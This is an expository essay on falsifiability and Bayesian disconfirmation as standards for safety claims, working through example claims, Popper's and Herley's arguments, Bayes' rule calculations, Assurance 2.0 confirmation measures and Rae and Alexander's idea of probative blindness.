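# Falsifiability and Bayesian disconfirmation as standards for safety claims

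## What a safety claim is and how evidence can count against it

Falsifiability and Bayesian disconfirmation are two standards for deciding whether a claim is open to evidence. A claim is falsifiable if at least one possible observation would contradict it. It meets the Bayesian standard if some evidence that people could obtain would lower its probability. Philosophers of science developed both standards for scientific theories, but the same question arises whenever someone has to rely on a machine that could hurt people.

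### Safety claims and safety cases

A safety claim is a statement that, under specified conditions, a system will not cause a given harm, or will cause it no more often than a given rate. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that an AI model lacks some harmful capability.

Developers normally present such claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British Ministry of Defence wants the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", according to its guidance for equipment projects, ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe the usual layout as a tree, with a broad claim at the top, narrower claims supporting it, and evidence at the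 bottom, meaning records of observations or experiments. They treat every claim as a proposition about the system and its surroundings that is either true or false. Broad claims are hard to test directly, so developers have to refine them until they are specific enough for evidence to support. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) includes this requirement in its worked example about AI models and cyberattacks.

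The standard matters because somebody has to decide whether to rely on a safety claim before the harm has had a chance to occur. According to ASEMS Online, Ministry of Defence projects must produce a safety case report before user trials, again before production and again before the equipment enters service. The reports begin to include data on how often safety-relevant events happen only once the equipment is in operation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the same order for decisions to build, buy, deploy or license a system, and adds that the developer writes the case.

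Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, write that petrochemical, nuclear and railway operators used to change their systems largely after accident investigations, if they changed them at all. Safety cases were partly a response to those accidents. Assessors who act before an accident have less evidence, however. Lee and colleagues note that much discussion of AI safety is "pre-harm", meaning that people infer how severe a harm would be without having observed it.

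A decision-maker who cannot wait for an accident needs another way to discover that a safety claim is wrong. If no finding could count against the claim, the evidence for it might look just as good for a dangerous system as for a safe one. This worry is an old one, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges critics' complaint that safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and review.

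### Five specimen claims

Safety claims differ in logical form, which determines how an observation could count for or against them. The five examples below cover the forms that cause most of the disagreement.

| | Claim | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | "The interlock never lets the door open while the beam is on." | Universal |
| (b) | "The battery vents smoke less than once in ten million flight hours." | Probabilistic |
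| (c) | "All credible hazards have been identified." | Universal, with an elastic word |
| (d) | "The system is acceptably safe." | Evaluative |
| (e) | "Without this measure an accident will happen." | Open-ended prediction |

An interlock is a device that blocks an action while a dangerous condition holds. The interlock in claim (a) keeps people out of a room while a radiation beam is running. The claim is that the door is shut at every moment when the beam is on. Logicians call this a universal statement because it is about every member of a class.

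Claim (b) is about a rate, which gives each possible service record a probability but does not determine which record will occur. Suppose ventings occur independently of one another and the true rate is exactly the limit of one in ten million hours. Over ten million hours of flight, the probability of no venting is then about 37 per cent, of exactly one also about 37 per cent, and of two or more about 26 per cent.

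Claim (c), that every credible hazard is on the list, is also universal. It is seldom the top-level claim of a safety case, but the top-level claim can depend on it. Developers often argue hazard by hazard, showing how the design deals with each, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the conclusion follows only if there is also evidence that the list is complete. If an engineer later finds an unlisted hazard, it is an exception to claim (c) only if it was credible. Two people can agree on every physical fact about the hazard and still disagree about whether it was credible, because the word can be read more or less strictly.

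Claim (d) is the usual top claim. To call a system acceptably safe is to compare its risk with the risk that people ought to accept, so the claim has a factual part and an evaluative part. Kaas and Habli separate the two with the example of a lift. That its cables can bear a hundred times the weight of the lift and its load is a fact about steel; whether they ought to bear a thousand times as much is a value judgement. Kaas and Habli conclude that a safety claim is descriptive all the same, because somebody made the value judgement earlier, when setting the threshold. (They concede that in practice two people may look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it meets the threshold.)

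Their conclusion depends on somebody having set a definite threshold, and working definitions vary in how definite a threshold they set. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes "acceptably safe" to mean that the system meets its safety requirements adequately enough for the responsible officials to sign them off. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, prefers "absence of unreasonable risk" as the top claim, arguing that engineers and the wider public understand "safe" differently. Both definitions give an assessor more guidance, but "adequately" and "unreasonable" are evaluative words too.

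Claim (e) is a claim of danger, of the kind people make when they argue for a safety measure. It is a conditional with the form "if the measure is absent, an accident happens at some later moment." The second half is an existential statement, a statement that something of a certain kind exists, and it sets no date by which the accident must happen. Claim (a), by contrast, amounts to a denial that any moment of a certain kind exists.

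### Refutation by contradiction

In the simplest case, evidence counts against a claim by contradicting it. The claim implies that an observation will turn out one way, it turns out another way, and so the claim is false. Logicians call this inference modus tollens. If claim (a) is true, the door will stay shut when a technician pulls the handle with the beam on. If the door opens, claim (a) is false, however many times the door stayed shut before.

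A single opening disproves the universal claim that the door never opens, but ten thousand pulls on a door that stays shut cannot prove it, because the door could still open on the next pull. Karl Popper (1902–1994), the philosopher who made openness to contradiction the mark of a scientific theory, put this asymmetry at the centre of his work. He read universal statements as prohibitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that "All As are X" is equivalent to "No A is not-X", so one A that is not X disproves it. The report that disproves it must have the specific form "There is an X at Y", which Popper called a basic statement. For example, "The door of this room stood open at 14:05 on Tuesday with the beam on" is a basic statement that contradicts claim (a).

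Existential statements have the reverse asymmetry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example "unicorns exist". Finding one unicorn would prove it, but failing to find any in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. The accident in claim (e) has the same form, except that the search is over times instead of places.

A claim is falsifiable if an observation could contradict it, even if nobody ever makes that observation. It is refuted once somebody has made such an observation and others have accepted it. Claim (a) was falsifiable before anyone touched the handle. Acceptance is a separate step because, as Popper acknowledged, bias or measurement error can produce a result that only appears to conflict with the claim. For example, the lamp that shows the beam is on may have been faulty. The technician's prediction depended on both the claim and the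 assumption that the lamp works. Such an additional assumption, needed to derive a prediction from a claim, is called an auxiliary assumption.

### Lowered probability and Bayes' rule

Evidence can also count against a claim without contradicting it. Bayesians, who take their name from the eighteenth-century British cleric Thomas Bayes, treat belief as a matter of degree. The probability that a person gives to a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 80 per cent confidence is the same as odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then:

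posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, with *C* for the claim, *E* for the evidence and *P*(*E* | *C*) for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true:

$$\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}C \mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not-}C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}C)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of the claim, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes evidence that lowers a claim's probability as disconfirming it. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

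Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident in claim (b), which is odds of 99 to 1. The fleet then flies 10,000 hours, and a battery vents smoke during that time. If the claim is true, the probability of at least one venting in 10,000 hours is at most about 0.001. If the claim is false, and we assume the real rate is one venting in 100,000 hours, the probability is about 0.095. The likelihood ratio is 0.001 divided by 0.095, or roughly 0.0105. Multiplying 99 by 0.0105 gives posterior odds of about 1.04 to 1, which is a probability of 51 per cent. The venting does not contradict the claim, because about one in a thousand fleets with batteries at the limiting rate would see a venting that early.

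The answer depends heavily on the assessor's starting confidence and on the failure rate assumed if the claim is false. A second assessor who started at even odds would end at about 1 per cent. The two need not disagree about the likelihood ratio, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it an advantage of Bayes' theorem that people with different priors can often agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data. Here, however, the ratio also involves a choice, because "the claim is false" covers every rate above the limit. If the first assessor had assumed that a bad battery vents once in a million hours, the ratio would have been about 0.1, and confidence would have fallen only to 91 per cent. On the original figures, 10,000 hours without smoke would have made less difference, raising the first assessor's confidence from 99 per cent to 99.1.

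Contradiction is the extreme case of this scheme. If the claim rules out the evidence, the top of the likelihood ratio is zero and so are the posterior odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states the general rule that every possibility incompatible with the new evidence drops to probability zero. The rule assumes that the evidence is certain. An assessor who thinks the beam lamp might have been faulty will give claim (a) a very low but nonzero probability after Tuesday's test.

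A Bayesian can accept every genuine refutation, so the two standards disagree about claims that no observation could refute outright. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if some possible outcome is more probable on one than on the other. The Bayesian standard requires such a difference between a safety claim and its denial, and the outcome must be one that people can actually obtain. Claim (b) meets this standard, as the smoke showed, although no service record is logically incompatible with a low rate. A follower of Popper can reply that a claim is not open enough to refutation if every possible record has some probability under it. The disagreement is over whether some possible observation must contradict a safety claim before anyone relies on it, or whether it is enough that obtainable evidence could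 lower confidence in it.

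## The case for strict falsifiability

Popper required that a claim could be contradicted, not just that confidence in it could fall, because he thought observations can never support a universal claim. *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, in English 1959), starts from the gap between any number of clean trials and a universal statement such as claim (a). To cross that gap, a reasoner needs a principle of induction, a rule that allows inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. But that principle is itself a universal statement, so establishing it from experience would require a second principle of induction, and establishing the second would require a third. Popper thought that calling the conclusion only probable didn't help, because the rule that assigns the probability would need the same kind of justification.

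Popper proposed that a statement should count as empirical only if experience could refute it, because refutation needs only deductive logic. By this standard, "It will rain here tomorrow" is empirical, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not. He offered the standard as a convention to be judged by its consequences, not as a test of meaning. An unfalsifiable safety claim can therefore make sense and may even be true, but if it is false, no observation could reveal the error.

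### What a claim forbids

Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, defines the requirement exactly. A theory is falsifiable if it divides all conceivable basic statements, true or false, into two non-empty classes: those it contradicts, which Popper called its potential falsifiers, and those it permits. For claim (a), that the interlock never lets the door open while the beam is on, the potential falsifiers are all the basic statements that report an open door and a live beam at the same moment.

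On this account, a theory asserts only that its potential falsifiers are false. A theory with more potential falsifiers therefore tells us more about the world. Popper wrote of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say." Safety claims tend to lose content through provisos. For example, "The door never opens while the beam is on, if staff maintain the interlock properly" is consistent with every opening that somebody can blame on maintenance, which may be all of them unless the claim includes the maintenance schedule.

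Popper argued that anyone who looks for confirmations can find them for nearly every theory. He thought they should count only if they come from a risky prediction, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail. Conversational Leadership's *science as falsification* lists these among the conclusions of a lecture he reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations*. Ten thousand gentle pulls on the door handle are weak evidence for claim (a) if even a bad interlock would have held. Cutting the power to the interlock's sensor and then pulling is a more severe test, meaning one that would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were.

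Popper called a theory corroborated if it had withstood severe tests and no better theory had superseded it. Corroboration describes only a theory's past performance, and the theory may fail the next test. Popper said he never assumed that passing tests could establish a theory as true, or even probable.

A determined defender of a claim can always escape refutation, for example by distrusting the instruments, adding an assumption or changing what a word means. Popper conceded that nobody can produce a conclusive disproof (what a failed test refutes is a separate problem). He therefore added rules of conduct to the logic. An extra assumption is acceptable if it makes the whole system more testable, and a changed definition creates a new claim that needs its own test. An engineer who explains Tuesday's open door by a faulty beam lamp follows the spirit of these rules if others can examine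 the lamp.

One of Popper's rules fits safety claims badly. He wrote that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science", and he considered a theory falsified only once researchers had found a reproducible effect that refutes it. This makes sense for a physicist with one odd reading, but a plant operator cannot require a second explosion before rejecting the claim that explosions never happen. The rule demands both that other people can check the report and that the event can be made to recur. Refuting a claim that something never happens requires only the first, since wreckage and recordings can establish that an explosion took place even if nobody can repeat it.

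### Herley's argument about protective measures

The most thorough application of this standard to protection against harm comes from computer security. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked which claims about protective measures could ever be corrected by experience. He begins with undated predictions of harm, such as "Someone will guess this six-character password". Like claim (e), they can be verified but never falsified. Herley has used a six-character lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by his own argument this does not refute the prediction.

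He then turns to the word "secure". Let *Y* be the set of all passwords that will keep an account from harm. A theft shows that a password lies outside *Y*. Nothing could show that a password lies inside it, because membership depends on the whole of the future. Herley calls a set of this kind untestable. Now let *X* be the set of passwords that comply with some rule, such as a minimum of eight characters. People make two different claims for such a rule:

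- The rule is sufficient: every password that complies is secure (*X* ⊆ *Y*).
- The rule is necessary: every secure password complies (*Y* ⊆ *X*).

If a thief guesses a password that complies with the rule, that refutes the claim that compliance is sufficient for security. Refuting the claim that compliance is necessary would require a secure password that breaks the rule, and nobody can ever identify a password as secure. So no possible observation can refute a claim that a measure is necessary. The same proof applies to any measure against any harm, as long as "secure" means that the harm will never happen.

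The two claims are easy to confuse because the same evidence fits both. If a thief breaks into an account with a short password, the break-in is consistent with both "long passwords are enough" and "long passwords are indispensable". Someone with good evidence for the first can move to the second without risk of contradiction.

Mathematical proof does not avoid this problem, because a proof that a system is secure has to start from assumptions about attackers. If the designer assumed that attackers cannot do something they can, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. But no observation reveals that the designer overestimated attackers and gave the system a defence it doesn't need.

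Herley's practical conclusion is that defences pile up. A new attack, or merely a newly imagined one, can argue a measure in, but no observation can argue one out. Passwords are his main example. Users hear that a password should be long, contain special characters, differ for every account, never appear on paper and change regularly. Herley could find no organisation that supported such rules with evidence of better outcomes or with testable claims. (He does not infer that the rules are worthless, only that nobody receives any feedback on whether they work.)

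If people treat every rule that is sufficient against some attack as necessary, the rules can also become impossible to follow together. Herley gives the example of a user with 100 accounts, each with a different random 40-bit password. That user has to remember 4,000 random bits for the passwords and about 525 more for which password belongs to which account. Remembering all 4,525 bits is like memorising pi to 1,362 places. Nobody can do this, so users must neglect some of the advice, and they can't use untestable claims to choose which. Experts are not much help either, since the 231 in a survey Herley cites varied greatly in the importance they attached to different recommendations.

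### Stating the conditions for failure

A more modest defender claims only that a measure improves security. This claim is hard to falsify even by comparing people who use the measure with people who do not. If the comparison shows no difference, the defender can reply that the measure may help only in an emergency, as lifeboats do, that attackers may so far have had easier ways in, or that the attack may be too rare for the sample. Suppose the attack strikes one user in a million each year. Even if the measure stops every attack, we would have to follow three million of its users for a year before a record of no successful attacks was surprising, because a useless measure would produce the same record about 5 per cent of the time.

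Each of these replies is sometimes correct, but if the defender can always fall back on one of them, the claim is unfalsifiable again. Herley proposes that the defender state in advance the conditions under which the measure should make an observable difference. If those conditions hold and outcomes are still the same with and without the measure, the claim is false. The condition could be that the ship sinks far from help, for lifeboats, or that a thief already has the old password, for compulsory password changes.

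Researchers have examined a condition close to the second of these. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on accounts whose owners had to change their passwords. Many of the new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. Herley and van Oorschot count this as a severe test and conclude that the assumptions behind password expiry were false.

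Testing the repaired claim still requires comparing outcomes statistically, so a finding of "no difference" means only that any difference was too small to detect. That falls short of a contradiction in Popper's sense. The claim also includes no estimate of how often its condition arises, which anyone paying for a safety measure needs. For example, lifeboats may save everyone when a ship sinks far from help and still be a waste of money on a ferry that never leaves shallow water.

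### Refutation as a routine

Herley and van Oorschot also show how defining "secure" can turn a claim into a tautology. If a secure password is defined as one that withstands 10¹⁴ guesses, the claim that a secure password must withstand 10¹⁴ guesses only repeats the definition, and no prediction about thefts follows from it. Connecting the claim with thefts requires assuming that attackers can make guesses on that scale, and no observation refutes that kind of assumption.

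Their history of password rules shows how an error can persist without feedback. In the 1970s the computer scientists Morris and Thompson recommended capitals, digits and special characters, assuming these would push users towards random-looking strings. They also recommended that systems store passwords only in scrambled form. Scrambling made it hard to see what users were choosing, and for three decades few people checked. Recent measurements show that the rules did not have the predicted effect. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), Herley said that the original error was excusable but the decades it took to notice were not. He advised people to describe what evidence would convince them that they were wrong.

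Researchers have resisted even stating their hypotheses explicitly. Herley and van Oorschot report that the organisers of one security workshop spent three years trying to make contributors do so. The effort had almost no effect, because enforcing the requirement would have left the workshop without papers.

In *Guarantees in Security*, Marcel Böhme (2024) builds a working method on the same logic. He holds that one security flaw is indisputable evidence against any claim that a system is secure, and that no evaluation, however good, proves a defence effective once and for all. His best example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers supported 8,700 lines of code with 200,000 lines of proof, including a proof that programs could not read one another's secrets. Four years after that proof, researchers published Spectre, an attack that recovers secrets from tiny differences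 in how long a processor takes to run a program. The proof was correct for its model of the system, but that model did not include timing.

Böhme recommends that developers expect such failures and search for them. They should protect a system, look for a successful attack, repair both the system and the technique that missed the flaw so that the repairs cover the most general version of the attack, and then repeat the process. Developers could use this process to explain every failure after the event, but Popper's rule that extra assumptions must make a theory more testable guards against this. A revised claim for seL4 that also rules out leaks through timing forbids more than the old one, so attackers have more ways to refute it.

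### The specimen claims under the strict standard

Only one of the five specimen claims passes as it stands.

| Claim | Strict verdict | What would make it falsifiable |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The interlock never lets the door open while the beam is on. | Passes | Nothing further |
| (b) The battery vents smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. | Fails | A rule, fixed in advance, for which records count as refutations |
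| (c) All credible hazards have been identified. | Fails as worded | A definition of "credible", fixed before the search |
| (d) The system is acceptably safe. | Fails as worded | Measurable criteria in place of "acceptably" |
| (e) Without this measure an accident will happen. | Fails | A date, or conditions under which the measure must show an effect |

Claim (a), that the harm does not happen with this interlock in place, has the same form as Herley's claims of sufficiency. Claim (b) fails the falsifiability standard because every possible service record has some probability under it. This verdict is the hardest to accept because engineers rely on claims about rates all the time.

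Claim (c) resembles "a sufficiently motivated attacker", a phrase that Herley criticises and that is so vague that nobody can ever show the condition holds. If the developers define a credible hazard as any failure of a single component that could injure someone, an inspector can falsify the claim by finding an unlisted valve whose failure could scald an operator. If they instead defined it so narrowly that almost nothing counted, the claim would still be falsifiable but, as Popper's remark about prohibitions implies, would have very little content.

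Criteria can make the factual part of claim (d) testable in the same way, but no observation can contradict the judgement that a system which meets them is acceptable. Popper held that untestable statements can still be meaningful, so he did not have to dismiss this judgement as nonsense. People have to defend it by argument instead of by testing.

Claim (e) is the open-ended prediction from the start of Herley's argument, and undated predictions of AI catastrophe have the same form. The strict standard admits "this system never causes harm" and excludes "this system will cause harm one day", even though the first may be false and the second true. Passing the standard means that a claim can be tested, which is not a reason to trust it.

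### When only the disaster could refute the claim

Falsifiability alone is a weak requirement for a claim about a rare disaster. "This dam will not fail in its hundred years of service" has many potential falsifiers, but all of them are observations of the dam failing. The claim is therefore falsifiable, but the only evidence that could contradict it would come too late to help the people downstream. Popper noted that logic may decide whether a statement is testable but is not concerned with whether anyone tries to test it. People who live below a dam need someone to test the claim before the dam fails.

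Popper's account of testing suggests a reply. In it, researchers combine a theory with statements they already accept, deduce predictions that are easy to check, and check them. Similarly, an engineer can combine the dam's design with accepted mechanics to predict, say, that water pressure in the foundations will stay below a certain value while the reservoir fills. Gauge readings can show that this prediction is false years before the wall moves. So safety claims have to meet a stronger standard than logical falsifiability. They must have consequences that somebody can test early and without causing the harm.

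However, the pressure limit follows from the engineers' reasons for believing the safety claim, not from the claim itself. A dam with high pressure in its foundations might still stand for a hundred years. A gauge reading above the limit therefore refutes the design argument by modus tollens, but doesn't refute the claim that the dam will not fail. One of Popper's rules could even seem to protect the claim, since he held that researchers need a good reason to drop a hypothesis that has proved itself in tests, though no regulator would want to reason that way about a dam.

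A strict falsificationist can deal with this by testing the safety case as a whole, so that if any step fails, the case fails. Before the reservoir fills, the developers would also have to specify which readings would make them withdraw the case, and commit to doing so. That commitment is a decision rather than a logical requirement, but Popper regarded all rules of method as conventions.

Claims about computer security are easier to test, because a friendly attacker can carry out a real attack. Böhme reports that a single contestant broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024, and that the flaws no longer exist. Chrome alone has about 3.5 billion users, so a criminal who found the same flaws could have done serious damage. Böhme adds that a system nobody has a reason to attack may only appear secure, and he recommends paying people to try. Engineers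 can't make a full-size dam collapse in the valley it serves as a test, so early tests of a dam will always test something less than the claim that it will stand.

### What survival shows about the next time

Wesley Salmon objected in *Rational Prediction* (1981) that, on Popper's account, the fact that a claim has passed every test so far gives no reason to expect it to pass the next one. Corroboration describes only a theory's past performance, but a radiographer who walks past the beam room every morning wants to know whether the door will be safe tomorrow.

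Compare claim (a) with an artificial rival: "Until the end of this year, the interlock never lets the door open while the beam is on; after that, it always does." Both claims rule out a great deal and are consistent with every test so far, but they imply opposite things about January. If the test record favours claim (a), it supports a conclusion about untested cases, which is the induction that Popper rejected. If it does not, the radiographer has no more reason to trust the door in January than to distrust it.

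Popper had already answered critics on this point in 1974. In a passage that *Salmon on rational prediction* (2020) quotes, he wrote that we may prefer a conjecture to its competitors if it is highly informative and has so far stood up to criticism. Salmon asked why that preference is rational when the purpose is prediction. He felt he had been "given the run-around" because he had asked how science could do without induction and had received an answer about the aim of science.

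The philosopher David Miller, who edited the *Popper Selections*, took a harder line. He held that nobody ever has good reasons of the kind Salmon asks for, and that a rational person can do without them. On his account, the radiographer accepts claim (a) because criticism has not eliminated it, and in accepting it she also accepts what it implies about tomorrow. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper*, a 2010 blog post, defends Popper with a related argument about justification. An argument makes its conclusion proven or probable only if its premises are proven or probable, and those premises would need further arguments, without end.

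The regress is a problem for every theory of evidence, so Salmon cannot claim that induction has a foundation that Popper's method lacks. But the radiographer only wants to know whether ten thousand clean trials of one interlock should leave her less worried than ten clean trials of another. Popper can say that the first is better corroborated and that she may prefer it, and Miller can say that criticism hasn't eliminated either one. Neither answer tells her how confident she can be that the door will stay shut, which she needs to know to decide whether to walk past it.

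## The case for the Bayesian standard

A Bayesian can give the radiographer a figure. Suppose she starts 90 per cent confident in claim (a) and thinks a faulty interlock would fail on about one pull in a thousand. Ten clean pulls raise her confidence only to 90.1 per cent, because a faulty interlock would survive ten pulls 99 per cent of the time. Ten thousand clean pulls raise it above 99.999 per cent.

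This doesn't solve the problem of induction. The rival claim, that the interlock works until the end of the year and always fails afterwards, gives every pull so far the same probability as claim (a) does, so the pulls cannot favour either one. She prefers claim (a) only because she gave the rival a tiny prior. She can use Bayes' rule to work out what her assumptions imply, but she has to choose them herself.

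### Three strengths of the standard

The Bayesian standard comes in a weak, a moderate and a strong version. Let *t* be the level of confidence at which the people responsible will accept a claim *C*. (Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a threshold of this kind as a first criterion for accepting a claim on its evidence.)

- Weak: people could obtain some evidence *E* that would lower the probability of the claim, so that *P*(*C* | *E*) < *P*(*C*).
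- Moderate: people could obtain some evidence that would lower it below the level needed for acceptance, so that *P*(*C* | *E*) < *t*.
- Strong: the claim meets the moderate standard, and somebody has looked for that evidence in a way that would probably have found it if the claim were false.

Critics call the weak version trivial, and it can certainly be met without affecting any decision. Take an assessor who is 99 per cent confident in a claim and needs 95 per cent to accept it. Evidence that is twice as probable if the claim is false lowers her confidence to 98 per cent, and she still accepts the claim. To change her decision, the evidence would have to be more than 5.2 times as probable if the claim is false. In general, with a prior of *p*, evidence can overturn acceptance only if

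$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}C)} < \frac{t/(1-t)}{p/(1-p)}$$

A colleague who started at 99.9 per cent would need evidence more than 52 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. The moderate standard therefore depends on the assessor as well as the claim, so a claim that one person could revise can be practically closed to revision for another.

The strong version also requires developers to search for evidence against a claim, because a claim can meet the moderate standard when it is written even if nobody looks for that evidence for years afterward. Bloomfield and Rushby make the search part of the safety case. Developers have to look for defeaters, meaning specific reasons to doubt the case, and record how they dealt with each. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim, and a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.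 They also suggest writing a countercase, a full safety case for the opposite conclusion.

### Why a test must be able to lower confidence

A test either produces a result *E* or does not. The probability of the claim is therefore the probability that the claim is true and *E* occurs, plus the probability that the claim is true and *E* does not occur. Writing each part as a product gives:

$$P(C) = P(E)\,P(C \mid E) + P(\text{not-}E)\,P(C \mid \text{not-}E)$$

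The right-hand side is the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each result, so the expected posterior equals the prior. An average cannot be lower than all the values in it, so if one result would raise confidence, the other must lower it. Anyone who would be reassured by a pass must therefore be prepared to be less confident after a failure.

In an example with invented numbers, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a system is safe. A safe system passes a certain test with probability 0.98 and an unsafe one with probability 0.70.

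| Result | Probability of the result | Confidence afterwards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.952 | 0.882 / 0.952 = 0.926 | 0.882 |
| Failure | 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.048 | 0.018 / 0.048 = 0.375 | 0.018 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.900 |

A pass adds less than three percentage points to the assessor's confidence that the system is safe, while a failure takes away more than fifty. These changes cancel out on average because a pass is about twenty times as probable as a failure. The test is still worth running because confidence tends to rise if the system is safe, to an average of 0.915, and fall if it is unsafe, to an average of 0.761.

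A pass is also weaker evidence when staff explain failures away. Suppose they blame every failure on the equipment and run the test up to three times until it passes. If the runs are independent, an unsafe system now passes with probability 0.973, and a pass raises confidence from 0.90 to only 0.902. With no limit on the number of attempts, every system eventually passes, so a recorded pass is no evidence of safety.

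Popper thought confirmations should count only when they came from risky predictions. The expected-posterior rule leads to a similar requirement, but it doesn't require that any result contradict the claim. In the example, a failure does not contradict the claim that the system is safe, because one in fifty safe systems fails.

### Weighing evidence in Assurance 2.0

A high posterior does not show that the evidence was any good. After the pass, the assessor is 92.6 per cent confident, but she was 90 per cent confident before anyone ran the test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, therefore ask how much each item of evidence changed the probability of its claim. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and reviewing safety cases, and under it developers may reason from a claim at the bottom of the tree only if the evidence for that claim carries enough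 weight. To judge the weight they use confirmation measures, which are formulas for how strongly a piece of evidence supports or undermines a claim. Three of them are:

- the difference, which the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed: *P*(*C* | *E*) − *P*(*C*)
- the log ratio, from the economist John Maynard Keynes: log [*P*(*C* | *E*) / *P*(*C*)]
- the log likelihood ratio, which I. J. Good developed from his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing: log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not-*C*)]

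All three are positive for evidence that supports the claim, zero for irrelevant evidence, and negative for evidence against it. But they can rank evidence differently, as three invented cases show (logarithms are base 10).

| Change in confidence | Difference | Log ratio | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.04 | **1.04** |
| From 0.50 to 0.75 | **0.25** | 0.18 | 0.48 |
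| From 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.04 | **0.70** | 0.72 |

Each measure gives the highest score to a different case. Someone who is already 90 per cent confident can gain at most ten percentage points, so the difference cannot exceed 0.10 and the log ratio cannot exceed 0.046, however good the evidence is. The log likelihood ratio has no such limit.

All three measures rise with the posterior, so they agree on which of two items of evidence about the same claim is stronger, provided the assessor starts from the same prior. They can disagree when someone compares evidence for different claims, for example to find the weakest step in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the measures to agree in most assurance work, where people want strong evidence, and advise assessors to apply the ideas qualitatively instead of making any one number a rigid criterion. This advice is sensible because a single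 cut-off on the log ratio would reject even excellent evidence for claims that engineers already had good reason to believe. Numbers are also hard to obtain, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* when they applied Assurance 2.0 to a claim about an AI model.

Bloomfield and Rushby put more weight on the requirement that evidence discriminate between a claim and its negation, the counterclaim. A test that safe systems pass 98 per cent of the time is weak evidence of safety if unsafe systems pass it 70 per cent of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether a program's output is correct. Suppose the testers validated the oracle thoroughly on the previous version of a program, and the requirements have since changed slightly. The results of that validation would be the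 same whether or not the oracle can handle the new requirements, so their likelihood ratio is 1. Without further information about the oracle, they are not evidence that it can handle the new requirements.

Evidence should also be diverse, because it needs to discriminate between a true claim and a false one. After a long run of successful tests, another success is likely whether or not the claim is true. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, is more likely than another test to find a problem that the earlier tests missed.

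An observation that fits a claim can still count against it. Bloomfield and Rushby repeat Good's example about the claim that all ravens are black. In the example, we live in one of two possible worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as probable in the second world, where the claim is false, so someone who started at even odds should now give the claim a probability of about 9 per cent. Similarly, a near miss in which a spacecraft lands safely with a badly damaged heat shield fits the claim that debris never destroys a spacecraft, but such landings are much more probable if debris is dangerous.

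### Probative blindness

Regulators usually assume that an activity which demonstrates safety would have revealed danger if there had been any. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) studied activities for which this assumption is false. They call an activity probatively blind if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. In Bayesian terms, such an activity has a likelihood ratio close to 1, but people treat the ratio as much higher.

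Rae and Alexander looked for such activities in the records of four accidents: the 2013 battery failures on Boeing's 787, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout, the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and the deaths of four workers in an Australian home insulation programme in 2009 and 2010. For each accident, they listed the safety activities mentioned in official reports and supporting documents. They sorted these by whether anyone carried out the activity, whether people expected it to provide information about safety, whether the organisation's beliefs stayed the same afterwards, and whether the documents connect it with a cause of the accident.

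An activity counted as probatively blind only if all four answers were yes. A single no put it into one of four other groups: activities that nobody performed, those with no investigative purpose, those that changed beliefs but did not lead to effective action, and those irrelevant to the accident. Rae and Alexander inferred beliefs mainly from what decision-makers did, assuming that people had acted reasonably given what they believed, which rules out deliberate negligence from the start.

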